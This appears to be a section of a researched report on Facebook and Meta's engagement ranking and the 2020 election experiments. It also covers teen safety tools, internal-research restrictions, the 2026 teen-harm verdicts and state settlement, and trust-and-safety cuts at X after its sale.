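In April 2019, one data scientist proposed that Facebook show people fewer reshared posts whose original authors they did not know. Staff later focused on a term in the ranking formula called downstream MSI. This term moved a post up in a person's feed if the system predicted that the post would attract comments and shares as it passed from user to user, even if that person was unlikely to react to it. The table shows what happened to the main proposals that reached a decision.

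| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Count every emoji reaction as four likes instead of five | Adopted |
| April 2019 | Push down posts with unusually many angry reactions | Adopted, but the documents do not make clear where or with what effect |
| July to late 2019 | Count "angry" and some other reactions for less than "love" | Refused |
| Spring 2020 | Reduce the downstream term for political and health posts | Adopted |
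| April 2020 | Do the same for other kinds of post | Refused if it would noticeably reduce MSI |
| 2020 | Count every emoji reaction as one and a half likes | Adopted |
| September 2020 | Count "angry" for nothing and "love" and "sad" as two likes | Adopted |
| January 2021 | Limit the weight of live video to 60, down from as much as 600 | Adopted as an emergency measure after the riot at the US Capitol |
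| August 2021 | Give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts | Facebook expanded its tests |

Facebook made every change in the table before the Journal's first article. But it was under public criticism throughout, so the timing does not show that reputation was irrelevant. Hagey and Horwitz reported that the August 2021 tests were part of a wider effort to show less politics, which followed user surveys and criticism of the platform's role in the events leading up to the riot. Bad publicity probably helped change how Facebook ranked political posts.

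It did much less for the rest of the feed. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, briefed Zuckerberg on extending the downstream fix beyond politics and health. He was open to testing it, she wrote afterwards, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," even though MSI was the metric the fix was meant to correct.

After three years of delay, Facebook stopped giving the angry reaction any weight. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity did not change. Staff attributed Facebook's refusal to do this in 2019 to caution about valuing some emotions over others, and one argued that angry posts might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes. Some harmful features of a ranking system evidently survive because nobody in charge wants to make the decision, even when fixing them would have almost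 no downside.

### Safety work outside the United States

According to one of the documents, 87 percent of Facebook's budget for time spent classifying misinformation went to the United States, although about 10 percent of its daily users lived in North America. Facebook replied that the figure excluded third-party fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries. The figure also covers only one kind of safety work, so it isn't the American share of Facebook's total safety spending.

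The imbalance made the disputes over ranking more important for countries such as Myanmar and Ethiopia. A company has to build and check hate speech detection software for each language, and people used Facebook in more than 100. A change to the weight of a reshare or an emoji applies to all of them at once. One employee argued similarly in 2019 that lowering the value of some emoji would be easier than trying to identify toxic comments.

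By April 2020 Facebook was already changing the downstream term in a few countries, including Myanmar and Ethiopia. Its 2018 list of reforms for Myanmar had not included any such change. The hatred that preceded the killing of Meareg Amare in Ethiopia in November 2021 therefore spread after Facebook had begun to adjust its ranking there. The documents do not show how large the adjustment was.

### The experiments of 2020

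Staff had shown that the ranking affected which posts people wrote and saw, but it is harder to find out whether it changed what readers believed. Meta and a group of university researchers tested this during the 2020 US election and published the first results in 2023. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a proposed study only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academics had final say over what they wrote. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project independently, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

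*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that put some volunteers on a chronological feed from late September to late December. Their time on Facebook fell by about a fifth. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the ranking but removed all reshared posts.

| Effect on Facebook | Chronological feed | Feed without reshares |
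|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Down 21% | Down 5% |
| Political content | Up 15% | Down almost 20% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | Up 69% | Down 31% |
| Political polarization | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The chronological feed also contained 43 percent less uncivil content, which fits what Facebook's staff had found about a formula that rewarded argument.

Removing reshares went much further than the data scientist had proposed in 2019. It cut untrustworthy content by almost a third, with a quarter of the loss in viewing time. But people knew less about the news afterwards, because they had been getting a lot of reliable reporting through reshares.

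A third experiment reduced what people saw from politically like-minded friends, groups and pages by about a third, and again the researchers found no measurable change in attitudes. These results are strong evidence against the idea that changing someone's feed for three months will make them less partisan. They don't show what years of ranking may already have done. The researchers also changed only volunteers' feeds, while parties and publishers kept writing for everyone else. If the main damage from MSI was that it led parties in Poland and Spain to attack their rivals, changing a few readers' feeds would not undo it.

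Later experiments on X did find effects on opinion. In 2023 Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues studied 4,965 active users in the United States and found that the ranked feed moved their political views toward conservatism. The effect persisted after people returned to a chronological feed, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find antidemocratic and hostile partisan posts and move them within the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. This changed how the participants felt about the opposing party. X is more political than Facebook, so the results may not apply there, but they make it harder to treat the Facebook experiments as conclusive.

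### The dispute over the emergency measures

Facebook's ranked feed differed from its usual one during the 2020 experiments because the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, many of them meant to show people less news from untrustworthy sources. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used a different set of Meta's data to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent from election day to early March 2021, a period covering a little over half of the experiment. The original paper had not reported the changes, so readers could easily have concluded that Facebook's ordinary ranking protected people from misinformation.

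The correction probably shrinks the original finding but doesn't reverse it. Suppose the ranked feed contained 100 units of untrustworthy content during the experiment and the chronological feed contained 169. If the emergency measures cut the ranked feed's figure by 24 percent, that feed would have contained about 132 units without them (100 ÷ 0.76), and the chronological feed would still have contained 28 percent more. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and because a surge in false claims after the election may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

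Meta told the editor of *Science*, which had published the experiment, that the company had been open about the measures. Wagner agreed that Meta had announced changes publicly but said the researchers had not discussed them much, according to Courthouse News. No one outside Meta knows exactly when most of the 63 changes began or what each one did.

The measures are also evidence that Facebook could reduce misinformation through ranking. Facebook later withdrew the measures, and Bagchi and colleagues cite employees who said it did so for the sake of growth.

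### What changed for teenagers

Facebook's first concession after the articles was to suspend work on a version of Instagram for children aged 10 to 12, which it had not yet launched. The head of Instagram announced the decision on September 27, 2021, in *Pausing 'Instagram Kids' and Building Parental Supervision Tools* (Mosseri, 2021). The app would have carried no advertisements and required a parent's permission. Mosseri still thought it was a good idea, because children were already lying about their age to get onto the ordinary app, and he called the decision a pause to consult parents and regulators.

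He also promised tools that would let parents supervise teenagers' accounts if parent and teenager both agreed. Instagram was considering steering people toward new subjects if they dwelt on posts that might make them feel worse about themselves, and adding a "Take a Break" feature that would let them pause their accounts. These measures did not change what the app's ranking was built to increase.

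Facebook introduced such a feature in November 2019, before the scandal. Project Daisy hid the number of likes on posts to relieve teenagers' anxiety about them. According to the Shorenstein Center, internal documents suggest that the company also hoped it would improve its reputation. The feature may still be useful, but that motive is a reason to check how well such measures work.

Meta made a larger change in September 2024, when it introduced Teen Accounts on Instagram. These accounts were private by default, blocked messages from strangers, and used the strictest setting for sensitive content. They also showed a reminder to leave the app after 60 minutes a day and muted notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Anyone under 16 needed a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Meta enrolled teenagers automatically, which was a real advance on the optional tools of 2021 because few families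 use optional tools.

Meta announced Teen Accounts three years after the articles, when it faced lawsuits from most American states. A House committee was about to take up the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that would have made platforms responsible for harmful design. The threat from the bill and the lawsuits probably explains the timing better than Haugen's documents do, although the documents had helped to produce both.

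### Testing the teen protections

In 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had himself testified against the company, led a review of Instagram's safety tools. He worked with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a university research group, and several campaign organizations. Meta listed 53 safety features for teenagers and parents, and the team tested 47 of them. It set up accounts posing as teenagers, parents and adults with bad intentions, then acted out situations in which each tool ought to work. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) gave the results:

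| Rating | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red: no longer available, or ineffective | 30 | 64% |
| Yellow: reduced harm, with notable limitations | 9 | 19% |
| Green: worked as advertised | 8 | 17% |

Some of the most important parts of Teen Accounts failed, including the limits on sensitive content and on contact from strangers. The "Take a Break" feature had disappeared. Instagram's search suggestions also led test accounts to material about suicide and self-harm that they had not searched for.

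The headline figure needs careful interpretation because the red group mixes tools that Meta had withdrawn with tools that failed, so a tool that Meta replaced with a better one could count against it. Meta's list was also a collection of announcements, some years old, and the campaign groups wanted the Kids Online Safety Act to pass. In the figure's favor, Béjar ran a first round of tests in March, the university team ran its own in June and July, and other researchers could repeat the tests.

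Meta said the review misrepresented its tools, and that teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Both accounts could be true, because a filter can reduce exposure on average and still fail in many of the situations testers try. Meta has the data to settle the question, but Fairplay complained that the company counts how many tools it has launched and does not publish how well they protect anyone.

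### Research inside Meta after Haugen

Haugen's disclosures also taught Meta that its own research could be used against it. In September 2025 six current and former researchers told Congress that the company had responded by controlling what its staff could find out. One of them, Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, had worked there from 2018 to 2024. He testified that after the disclosures Meta:

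- gave researchers on sensitive subjects a lawyer who had to approve their plans, data and reports at every stage;
- restricted which topics they could study and which questions they could ask;
- softened or removed findings in finished reports, and had some recordings and notes destroyed;
- closed off internal discussion groups, so that teams could no longer easily share results.

Sattizahn's examples came mostly from Meta's virtual reality headsets. In one survey, 44 percent of users reported some harm in the previous three weeks, most often rudeness. Among those who had experienced harm, 47 percent of women and 23 percent of men said it had caused them anxiety or stress. Sattizahn said Meta told him to present the problem as industry-wide, and that it removed the questions about emotional harm from later research because it considered the answers too risky to have.

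Jason Sattizahn said that his team learned in Germany that children using the headsets had received demands for sex acts and nude photographs, and that Meta ordered the evidence erased. Meta spokeswoman Dani Lever told The Washington Post that privacy law required the company to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verifiable consent. Sattizahn replied in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025) that the researchers had not interviewed the child or recorded anything that could identify the child, and that the mother had consented.

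Lever called the wider allegations a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative" (quoted in Savage, 2025, *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*). Meta denied having a blanket ban on research about children under 13 and denied that its lawyers edited results. Another spokesman said the company had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022.

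The main allegation was about restrictions on what the researchers could ask and report, so the number of studies does not rebut it. Sattizahn said that he and the other whistleblowers had carried out many of the 180 studies themselves, under those restrictions. The two sides directly contradict each other about the lawyers, and no court has decided who is right. The researchers' account deserves more weight than a spokesman's denial because they provided sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents, but they chose those documents to support a complaint.

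It is also uncertain how much of this Haugen caused. State attorneys general began investigating Instagram's effect on young people in November 2021, and a company facing lawsuits has its own reasons to put lawyers in charge of sensitive research. Her documents strengthened those reasons, and lawyers later used Meta's internal research in court. Researchers could now avoid creating evidence against the company by not asking about a danger. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blackburn cites guidance that researchers could not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss "dieting or body image concerns", the subject of the 2019 slide.

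## The teen-harm lawsuits and the 2026 settlement

In November 2021, two months after the first articles based on Frances Haugen's documents, a group of state attorneys general began investigating Instagram's effect on young people. Attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, can sue companies that deceive consumers, and a lawsuit lets them demand internal records. In October 2023, 33 states, by ComplexDiscovery's count, sued Meta together in federal court, and others sued in their own courts. New Mexico sued that December. Families and school districts filed thousands more cases against Meta and its rivals.

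The main results came in 2026, nearly five years after the disclosures. The last column shows how long Meta took to bring in the same amount from advertising in 2025.

| Who sued | Result for Meta in 2026 | Equivalent in advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|
| A young woman in Los Angeles | Jury awards $4.2 million in March | 11 minutes |
| New Mexico | Jury imposes a $375 million penalty in March; judge orders a $567 million fund in August | Under 2 days |
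| 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories | Settlement of $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion in August | 23 to 32 days |
| Texas | Separate settlement of more than $1 billion in August | About 2 days |

New Mexico's case over teenagers is separate from the one over Cambridge Analytica, in which a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion.

### Suing over design and deception

The states based their case on Meta's own conduct rather than on the content of particular posts. Other people wrote the posts, so a lawsuit claiming that teenagers were harmed by seeing them runs into Section 230. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) summarizes the complaint as alleging that Meta designed its apps in ways that drove excessive use, lied about their safety and illegally collected data from children under 13.

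The deception claims are the simplest because Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided. If a company tells parents that its app is safe when its own research suggests otherwise, the company itself made the misleading statement.

For claims about design, courts ask whether the duty the company allegedly broke comes from its role as a publisher. A duty to take down a libelous post comes from that role, but a duty to build a reasonably safe product may not. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim against Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. In 2025 Nevada's highest court allowed a claim that TikTok had built its app to keep young people on it for as long as possible.

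The Rohingya plaintiffs also argued that Facebook was a defective product, and they lost. The harm in their case came from what the posts said, whereas a teenager who scrolls until three in the morning loses sleep whatever the posts say.

The distinction between a platform's design and its posts is hard to maintain, though. Endless scrolling keeps people awake only if they want to see what comes next, so the harm comes from the design and the posts together. A judge can tell jurors to ignore the posts, but a company can't reorder a feed without changing which posts people see. It is therefore easier to win a design claim than to turn it into a court order about ranking.

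### The Los Angeles verdict

Kaley, the Los Angeles plaintiff, said she became addicted to YouTube and Instagram at a young age because of their attention-grabbing design. She had also sued Snap and TikTok, which settled before the trial. On March 25, 2026, the jury found that Meta and Google were negligent in designing their platforms and had failed to warn users of the dangers. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to Fortune (2026). Meta's share was $4.2 million and Google's $1.8 million, according to KSL's *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict*.

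Google's spokesman called YouTube "a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site", according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Meta and Google asked for a new trial, and Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused on June 9 (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026)). She held that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices, and noted that jurors had repeatedly been told not to consider content (The American Bazaar (2026)). Both companies took the case to the appeals court in July.

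The verdict did not require either company to change its product, and the damages were too small to matter to either company's finances. The threat to them is that many more plaintiffs could win similar awards. If 1,000 plaintiffs each won $4.2 million from Meta, it would owe $4.2 billion. But one jury's decision about one young woman is a poor guide to what the next jury will do, and the appeals court could still reject the legal theory that won the case.

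### New Mexico's two trials

New Mexico tried its claims in two stages. From February 2 to March 24 a jury considered whether Meta had misled people in the state. The judge told the jurors to count the people under 18 who had used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. They arrived at 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty for each:

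75,000 × $5,000 = $375 million.

Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024, so the jury's count equaled 38 percent of that number.

In May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury, heard the claim that Meta had created a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community has a right to, such as clean air. On August 6 he ruled for New Mexico in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

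Much of his evidence came from inside Meta. In August 2022 its researchers reported that 18.3 percent of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behavior associated with problematic use. In June 2023 they wrote that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". According to a June 2019 document, 26 percent of the accounts Instagram recommended to adults who groomed children belonged to teenagers. In 2020 an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80 percent of the rule-breaking contacts between adults and minors.

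The evidence on how much Meta had damaged teenagers' mental health was weaker. Zachary Ward, a health scientist who testified for the state, estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health problem that they would not have had without social media. He drew on published research and a 2023 survey of students, adjusting for the other influences the survey recorded. It is hard to tell from a single survey whether social media made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers turned to social media. Meta's experts testified that the research did not definitively establish cause and effect. The judge thought they had set aside too much of the evidence, and he accepted Ward's figures.

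Those figures cover all social media, and American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Meta's apps. In a 2024 Pew survey that the judge cited, 73 percent used YouTube daily, 57 percent TikTok, 50 percent Instagram and 20 percent Facebook. But school staff had told him that Instagram caused more of the trouble they saw than any other app.

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, on top of the jury's penalty. Of that, $420 million is for treating young people, and the rest is for screening, referrals, public education and administration. He cut the state's proposed 15-year plan to five years because a court can make a company address existing harm but can't make it fund a health service indefinitely. He reduced the amount again because other companies shared the blame.

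### What the New Mexico order requires

The judge also ordered changes to Facebook and Instagram in New Mexico. These are the main ones.

| Requirement | Kind of reform |
|---|---|
| Users under 18 get no more than 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined | Features and defaults |
| They get no push notifications at night or during school hours, with exceptions such as messages from people they are connected to | Features and defaults |
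| They see no like counts unless a parent agrees | Features and defaults |
| Adults cannot message minors they have no connection with, and Meta cannot recommend minors' accounts to them | Features and defaults |
| A person reviews every report of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours | Rules and staffing |
| Meta bans an adult after a single case of such exploitation | Rules and staffing |
| Meta's chatbots do not engage in romantic or sexual conversations with minors | Rules and staffing |
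| University review boards decide which researchers may use Meta's library of posts | Limits on access to data |

After Cambridge Analytica, Facebook gave itself the power to decide who could study its platform. The court took away part of that power with its requirement about researchers.

The 90-hour cap averages three hours a day, so it affects only heavy users. A teenager who spends two hours a day on Meta's apps would never reach it. The 1 percent of New Mexico's teenagers who used Facebook most spent at least 290 minutes a day on it, or 145 hours over 30 days, and the cap would cut that by more than a third.

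Biedscheid took many of the terms from Meta's own proposals and noted that the company had significantly improved its protections for teenagers during the lawsuit. He added a requirement that Meta not weaken the required protections for five years unless the state or the court agrees. Meta had been free to drop the "Take a Break" feature it promised in 2021. But he refused to appoint an outside monitor, so Meta will report on its own compliance twice a year. The five-year period also pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

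### Why the judge left the ranking alone

Meta's lawyers compared the company to a factory that pollutes the air, and the judge adopted the comparison. Facebook and Instagram are the factory, posts and advertisements are its products, and the harm to children is the pollution. A court can order the owner to stop polluting, but it should not close the factory or run it.

Biedscheid's own findings suggested that the ranking algorithms were part of the problem. He wrote that Meta's platforms were a nuisance "because their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that harmed teenagers. Arvind Narayanan testified that Meta could set other goals for its algorithms, for example by asking users more often what they value, or by measuring the value of a change over years instead of relying on short experiments. Biedscheid still ordered no changes to the design of the algorithms,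 autoplay or infinite scroll.

He felt free to restrict notifications and like counts because they have little to do with how Meta presents other people's posts. But autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations determine how users come across those posts. He thought an order to change the algorithms would probably violate both Section 230 and the First Amendment, which protects choices about what to publish.

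He also worried about fairness to Meta. Its rivals use the same features, but he had no power over those companies, so banning the features at Meta alone might unreasonably damage its business. He wrote that legislatures or regulators should deal with features the whole industry uses.

He also criticized the state's requests about the algorithms as "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". He thought granting them would be like putting the factory into receivership.

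A state could meet that last criticism by asking for a measurable result, such as a fall in the share of teenagers who use Instagram after midnight, and letting Meta work out how to achieve it. Biedscheid cited a 1974 case in which New Mexico's highest court upheld a similar order, which made the city of Hobbs improve the sewage leaving its treatment plant. Suing several companies at once would reduce the problem of competition. The legal objection is harder to overcome. Biedscheid had held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from liability for its design, but he thought it would probably prevent him from ordering a different ranking system.

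He came closest to regulating the ranking system when he barred Meta from recommending minors' accounts to adults the minors do not know. He believed that such recommendations caused the most serious harm. The system can still maximize engagement with everything else it recommends.

### The settlement with the states

The federal trial began in Oakland, California, on August 18, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey as the plaintiffs. In its second week, Meta settled with almost every state (Calvert, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, 2026), admitting no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement on August 26, the day the parties filed it (Mealey's, *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL*, 2026). She entered it as a consent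 judgment, a settlement that is also a court order, so the court can punish Meta for a breach.

Some of the terms become stricter, and the payments larger, if Meta's rivals accept similar limits.

| Term | As it stands | If rivals join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for users under 18, which a parent can lift | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night block for users under 18, which a parent can lift | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
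| How long the usage limits last | 5 years | Up to 10 years |
| Total payments to the states | $12.1 billion | $17.1 billion |

Other terms apply regardless of what Meta's rivals do. Meta must hide like and reaction counts from teenagers, mute their notifications at night and during school hours, and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must answer 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. It must also try to identify users under 18 and remove those under 13. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. The judgment also forbids Meta from misleading people about its safety features.

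Meta has six months to make the product changes, according to PPC Land (2026), which gives it until about the end of February 2027. It is too early to know how well the changes work.

The payments run over ten years. In equal installments, the guaranteed amount would come to

$12.1 billion ÷ 10 = $1.21 billion a year.

As a share of the $196.2 billion that Meta earned from advertising in 2025, that is

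1.21 ÷ 196.2 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent.

Meta takes in that much in a little over two days. Its advertising revenue grew by about $35 billion in 2025, almost three times the total it has guaranteed the states over the decade.

The time limits could cost Meta more than the payments, depending on how many teenagers would otherwise go over two hours and how many parents lift the limit. They also give Meta less reason to keep its heaviest young users scrolling, because ranking more absorbing videos first cannot keep a teenager watching past two hours a day. Meta's incentive is unchanged for everyone below the limit.

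### An optional feed

The settlement addresses the engagement-ranked feed only by letting teenagers opt out of it, so it remains their default. The California attorney general's list of terms includes "an option for users under 18 to have a non-personalized feed", meaning one that the company does not order by predictions about the individual user, such as a chronological feed.

*Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design*, from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a university center that studies technology policy, calls this the main gap in the agreement. It notes that the other feed might be full of spam or repetition, and that Meta has to remind teenagers only four times a year that it exists.

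Teenagers have rarely taken up such offers. The institute cites internal Meta data showing that fewer than 2 percent of users had adopted some of the safety tools, and that fewer than 1 percent of young Americans on its apps were enrolled in parental supervision. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that at the Oakland trial the states accused Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, of publicly promoting "Take a Break" when very few teenagers used it. If 2 percent of teenagers choose the new feed, the other 98 percent will still get the old ranking. More may choose it than used the older tools, because the reminders could help and a teenager can switch feeds without involving a parent. But its adoption rate would have to be many times higher than theirs to reach even a fifth of teenagers.

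The same inertia makes the time limits stronger, because parents who never open the settings will leave the two-hour limit and the night block in place. The limits will fail mostly where a teenager persuades a parent to lift them, or where Meta doesn't know a user's age. Biedscheid noted in New Mexico that users around 13 seldom have identification or purchase records that could confirm their age, and that federal privacy law restricts the data Meta may collect to estimate it.

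### How others judged the settlement

The attorneys general who negotiated the agreement had reason to praise it, and they described it in sweeping terms. Rob Bonta of California said Meta had agreed to "massive transformations". Dan Rayfield of Oregon said Meta would have to rebuild core parts of its apps around young users' safety, in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Dan Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement Forcing Meta to Redesign Instagram* (2026). Their description fits the time limits much better than the feed, because no American state had previously imposed such limits on Facebook and Instagram nationwide.

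The Knight-Georgetown Institute welcomed the limits and the auditor but worried about how the auditor would measure success. Meta could show that it had built every required tool even if teenagers were no safer, which is close to what Arturo Béjar's team alleged about Instagram's earlier protections. The public will see only redacted summaries of the audits, so outsiders will have trouble checking them.

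EPIC, a privacy group, wanted more done about how Meta collects and uses data. Calvert, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organization, was less concerned. He pointed out that both sides give something up in a settlement and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied.

Calvert's point explains why the states did not get everything, but not why they gave up changes to the feed, and the agreement gives no reason. The states would have known from the New Mexico decision, published 20 days earlier, that a judge might refuse to order changes to the ranking even after finding Meta liable. In a settlement, they could seek changes that a court could not order. But Meta had little reason to accept a new ranking objective if it thought it could keep the old one even after losing at trial.

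### Paying states to bring in rivals

Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits, because teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another". Limits on competitors would serve Meta's commercial interest, but this switching is a real weakness in the settlement, since a teenager who replaces an hour of Instagram with an hour of TikTok gets no more sleep.

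The agreement gives the states a $5 billion incentive to impose particular rules on Meta's competitors. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, wrote that she could find no precedent for a company paying state officials such a bounty. An attorney general is supposed to decide whether to sue TikTok based on the evidence against it, but the bounty gives that official a financial interest in the outcome. It also encourages the states to copy terms that Meta negotiated for itself, including the optional feed.

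TikTok settled with Alabama a month after Meta's agreement. Keller reports that TikTok made product concessions similar to Meta's, sometimes in identical language. It agreed to pay Alabama $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. The stricter limits at Meta depend on much wider agreement than one state's settlement with one rival. The Knight-Georgetown Institute names Snap, TikTok and Google as the companies whose consent could extend Meta's usage limits to ten years.

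The arrangement addresses the difficulty that Biedscheid faced in New Mexico. He could not bind companies that were not parties to the case, so he left the most profitable features alone. Meta and the states found a way to reach those companies, but they used it for time limits instead of those features.

### Laws that reach the feed

Legislatures can bind a whole industry at once, as Biedscheid said. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Meta has had such a feed in Europe for years. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says there is no measurable evidence that it has made young people more satisfied or improved their well-being. But if few of them use it, even a large benefit to those few would be hard to detect.

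The European Commission went further in February 2026, with a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the act. It objected to TikTok's highly personalized recommendations as well as to infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. It said TikTok would need to change the recommendation system itself, turn off infinite scroll after a time and introduce effective breaks. The preliminary finding does not bind TikTok, which can respond before the Commission decides.

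Under a 2024 California law on "addictive feeds", a platform may not show users it knows to be minors a feed based on their personal data unless a parent consents. As passed, the law also requires platforms, from January 2027, to make reasonable efforts to find out which users are minors. The settlement, by contrast, leaves the personalized feed on unless the teenager turns it off. Because few families change such settings, the California law would probably move far more teenagers to a different feed than the settlement would.

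Platforms have fought the California law in court. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected most of a challenge by NetChoice, a trade association, partly because judges would need to examine each company's feed separately. Two months later Meta asked a federal court in California to block the state's attorney general from enforcing the law against the company (*Complaint*, 2025).

California's law takes personalized ranking away from most minors, but even that law does not specify what a company's ranking should maximize, and it leaves the company to design the replacement. Facebook's 2020 experiments with chronological feeds suggest that simply removing the ranking may reduce compulsive use but make what teenagers see worse.

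### What the scandal contributed

The attorneys general began their investigation so soon after Haugen's disclosures that the two are almost certainly connected. When the Wisconsin Department of Justice announced the 2026 settlement, it still referred readers to its November 2021 press release about Instagram.

But Haugen's documents were not enough to win the cases. EPIC notes that the states relied heavily on Meta's internal research and messages, which they obtained through discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant records. Two of the documents that Biedscheid quoted date from August 2022 and June 2023, after Haugen left the company in 2021. She showed investigators that such research existed and roughly what to ask for, and the courts then forced Meta to produce far more of it.

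Some of the lawsuits would probably have come without Haugen. Alabama sued TikTok, which had never had a leak on the scale of hers. In 2023 the US surgeon general, the government's chief spokesman on public health, warned about social media's effects on young people and named features that maximize engagement. Parents and schools were complaining about all the platforms. Haugen's disclosures probably made the cases against Meta earlier and stronger, and those cases then gave other states a model to copy.

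Meta's concessions followed the legal danger more closely than the publicity. In 2021, at the height of the scandal, it offered optional tools. In 2024, after most states had sued, it added a 60-minute reminder that teenagers could ignore. In August 2026, after two juries had found against it and while a third was hearing evidence, it accepted a limit that only a parent can lift. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, credited "the prospect of paying real money", along with damaging testimony and a bill then before California's legislature.

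The testimony was damaging partly because Meta's researchers were still asking awkward questions in June 2023, despite the restrictions that Jason Sattizahn described to Congress. An attorney general who sues over one of Meta's newer products may find much less evidence in the company's files.

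## Commitments withdrawn between 2022 and 2026

While the lawsuits over teenagers moved through the courts, Twitter, Meta and YouTube dropped many of the rules and cut much of the staff they had added after earlier scandals. Some of these withdrawals saved money, and others pleased politicians who considered content moderation itself the real scandal.

### Twitter after its sale

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X the next year. He said he wanted to protect free speech, and he also wanted to cut costs at a company that was losing money. Australia's online safety regulator later obtained figures from X on its trust and safety staff, the people who write and enforce its rules. Value the Markets' *X Corp. has slashed 30% of trust and safety staff* gave the counts:

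| Trust and safety staff | Just before the sale | End of May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees and contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by the company | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

X lost only 13 percent of its moderators overall, but four out of five of the engineers who worked on safety. It also cut its public policy staff by almost 80 percent, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*.

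The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, found that daily use of one racist slur tripled after Musk took over Twitter (now X). Slurs against gay men rose by 58 percent and slurs against transgender people by 62 percent, according to Issue One's *Big Tech's Broken Promises*, a list of commitments that technology companies abandoned. Word counts can't show how many people saw the slurs or whether the writers meant them as abuse. X sued CCDH, and a court dismissed the case.

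Many large advertisers left X. They told a court that each had independently chosen other platforms because Musk had fired the employees who kept the site suitable for family brands (Scarcella, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott*). Advertising had supplied about 90 percent of Twitter's revenue, much of it from big companies, so X was far more vulnerable to losing advertisers than Facebook had been in the boycott of July 2020.

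SpaceX, which now owns X, disclosed in 2026 that the division containing X and Musk's AI company, xAI, had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reported that this was about a third less than Twitter alone had once brought in per quarter. X's own revenue must have fallen by more than a third, because the $818 million includes xAI's sales. Some advertisers had returned, but Social Media Today judged that X was still far from recovering.

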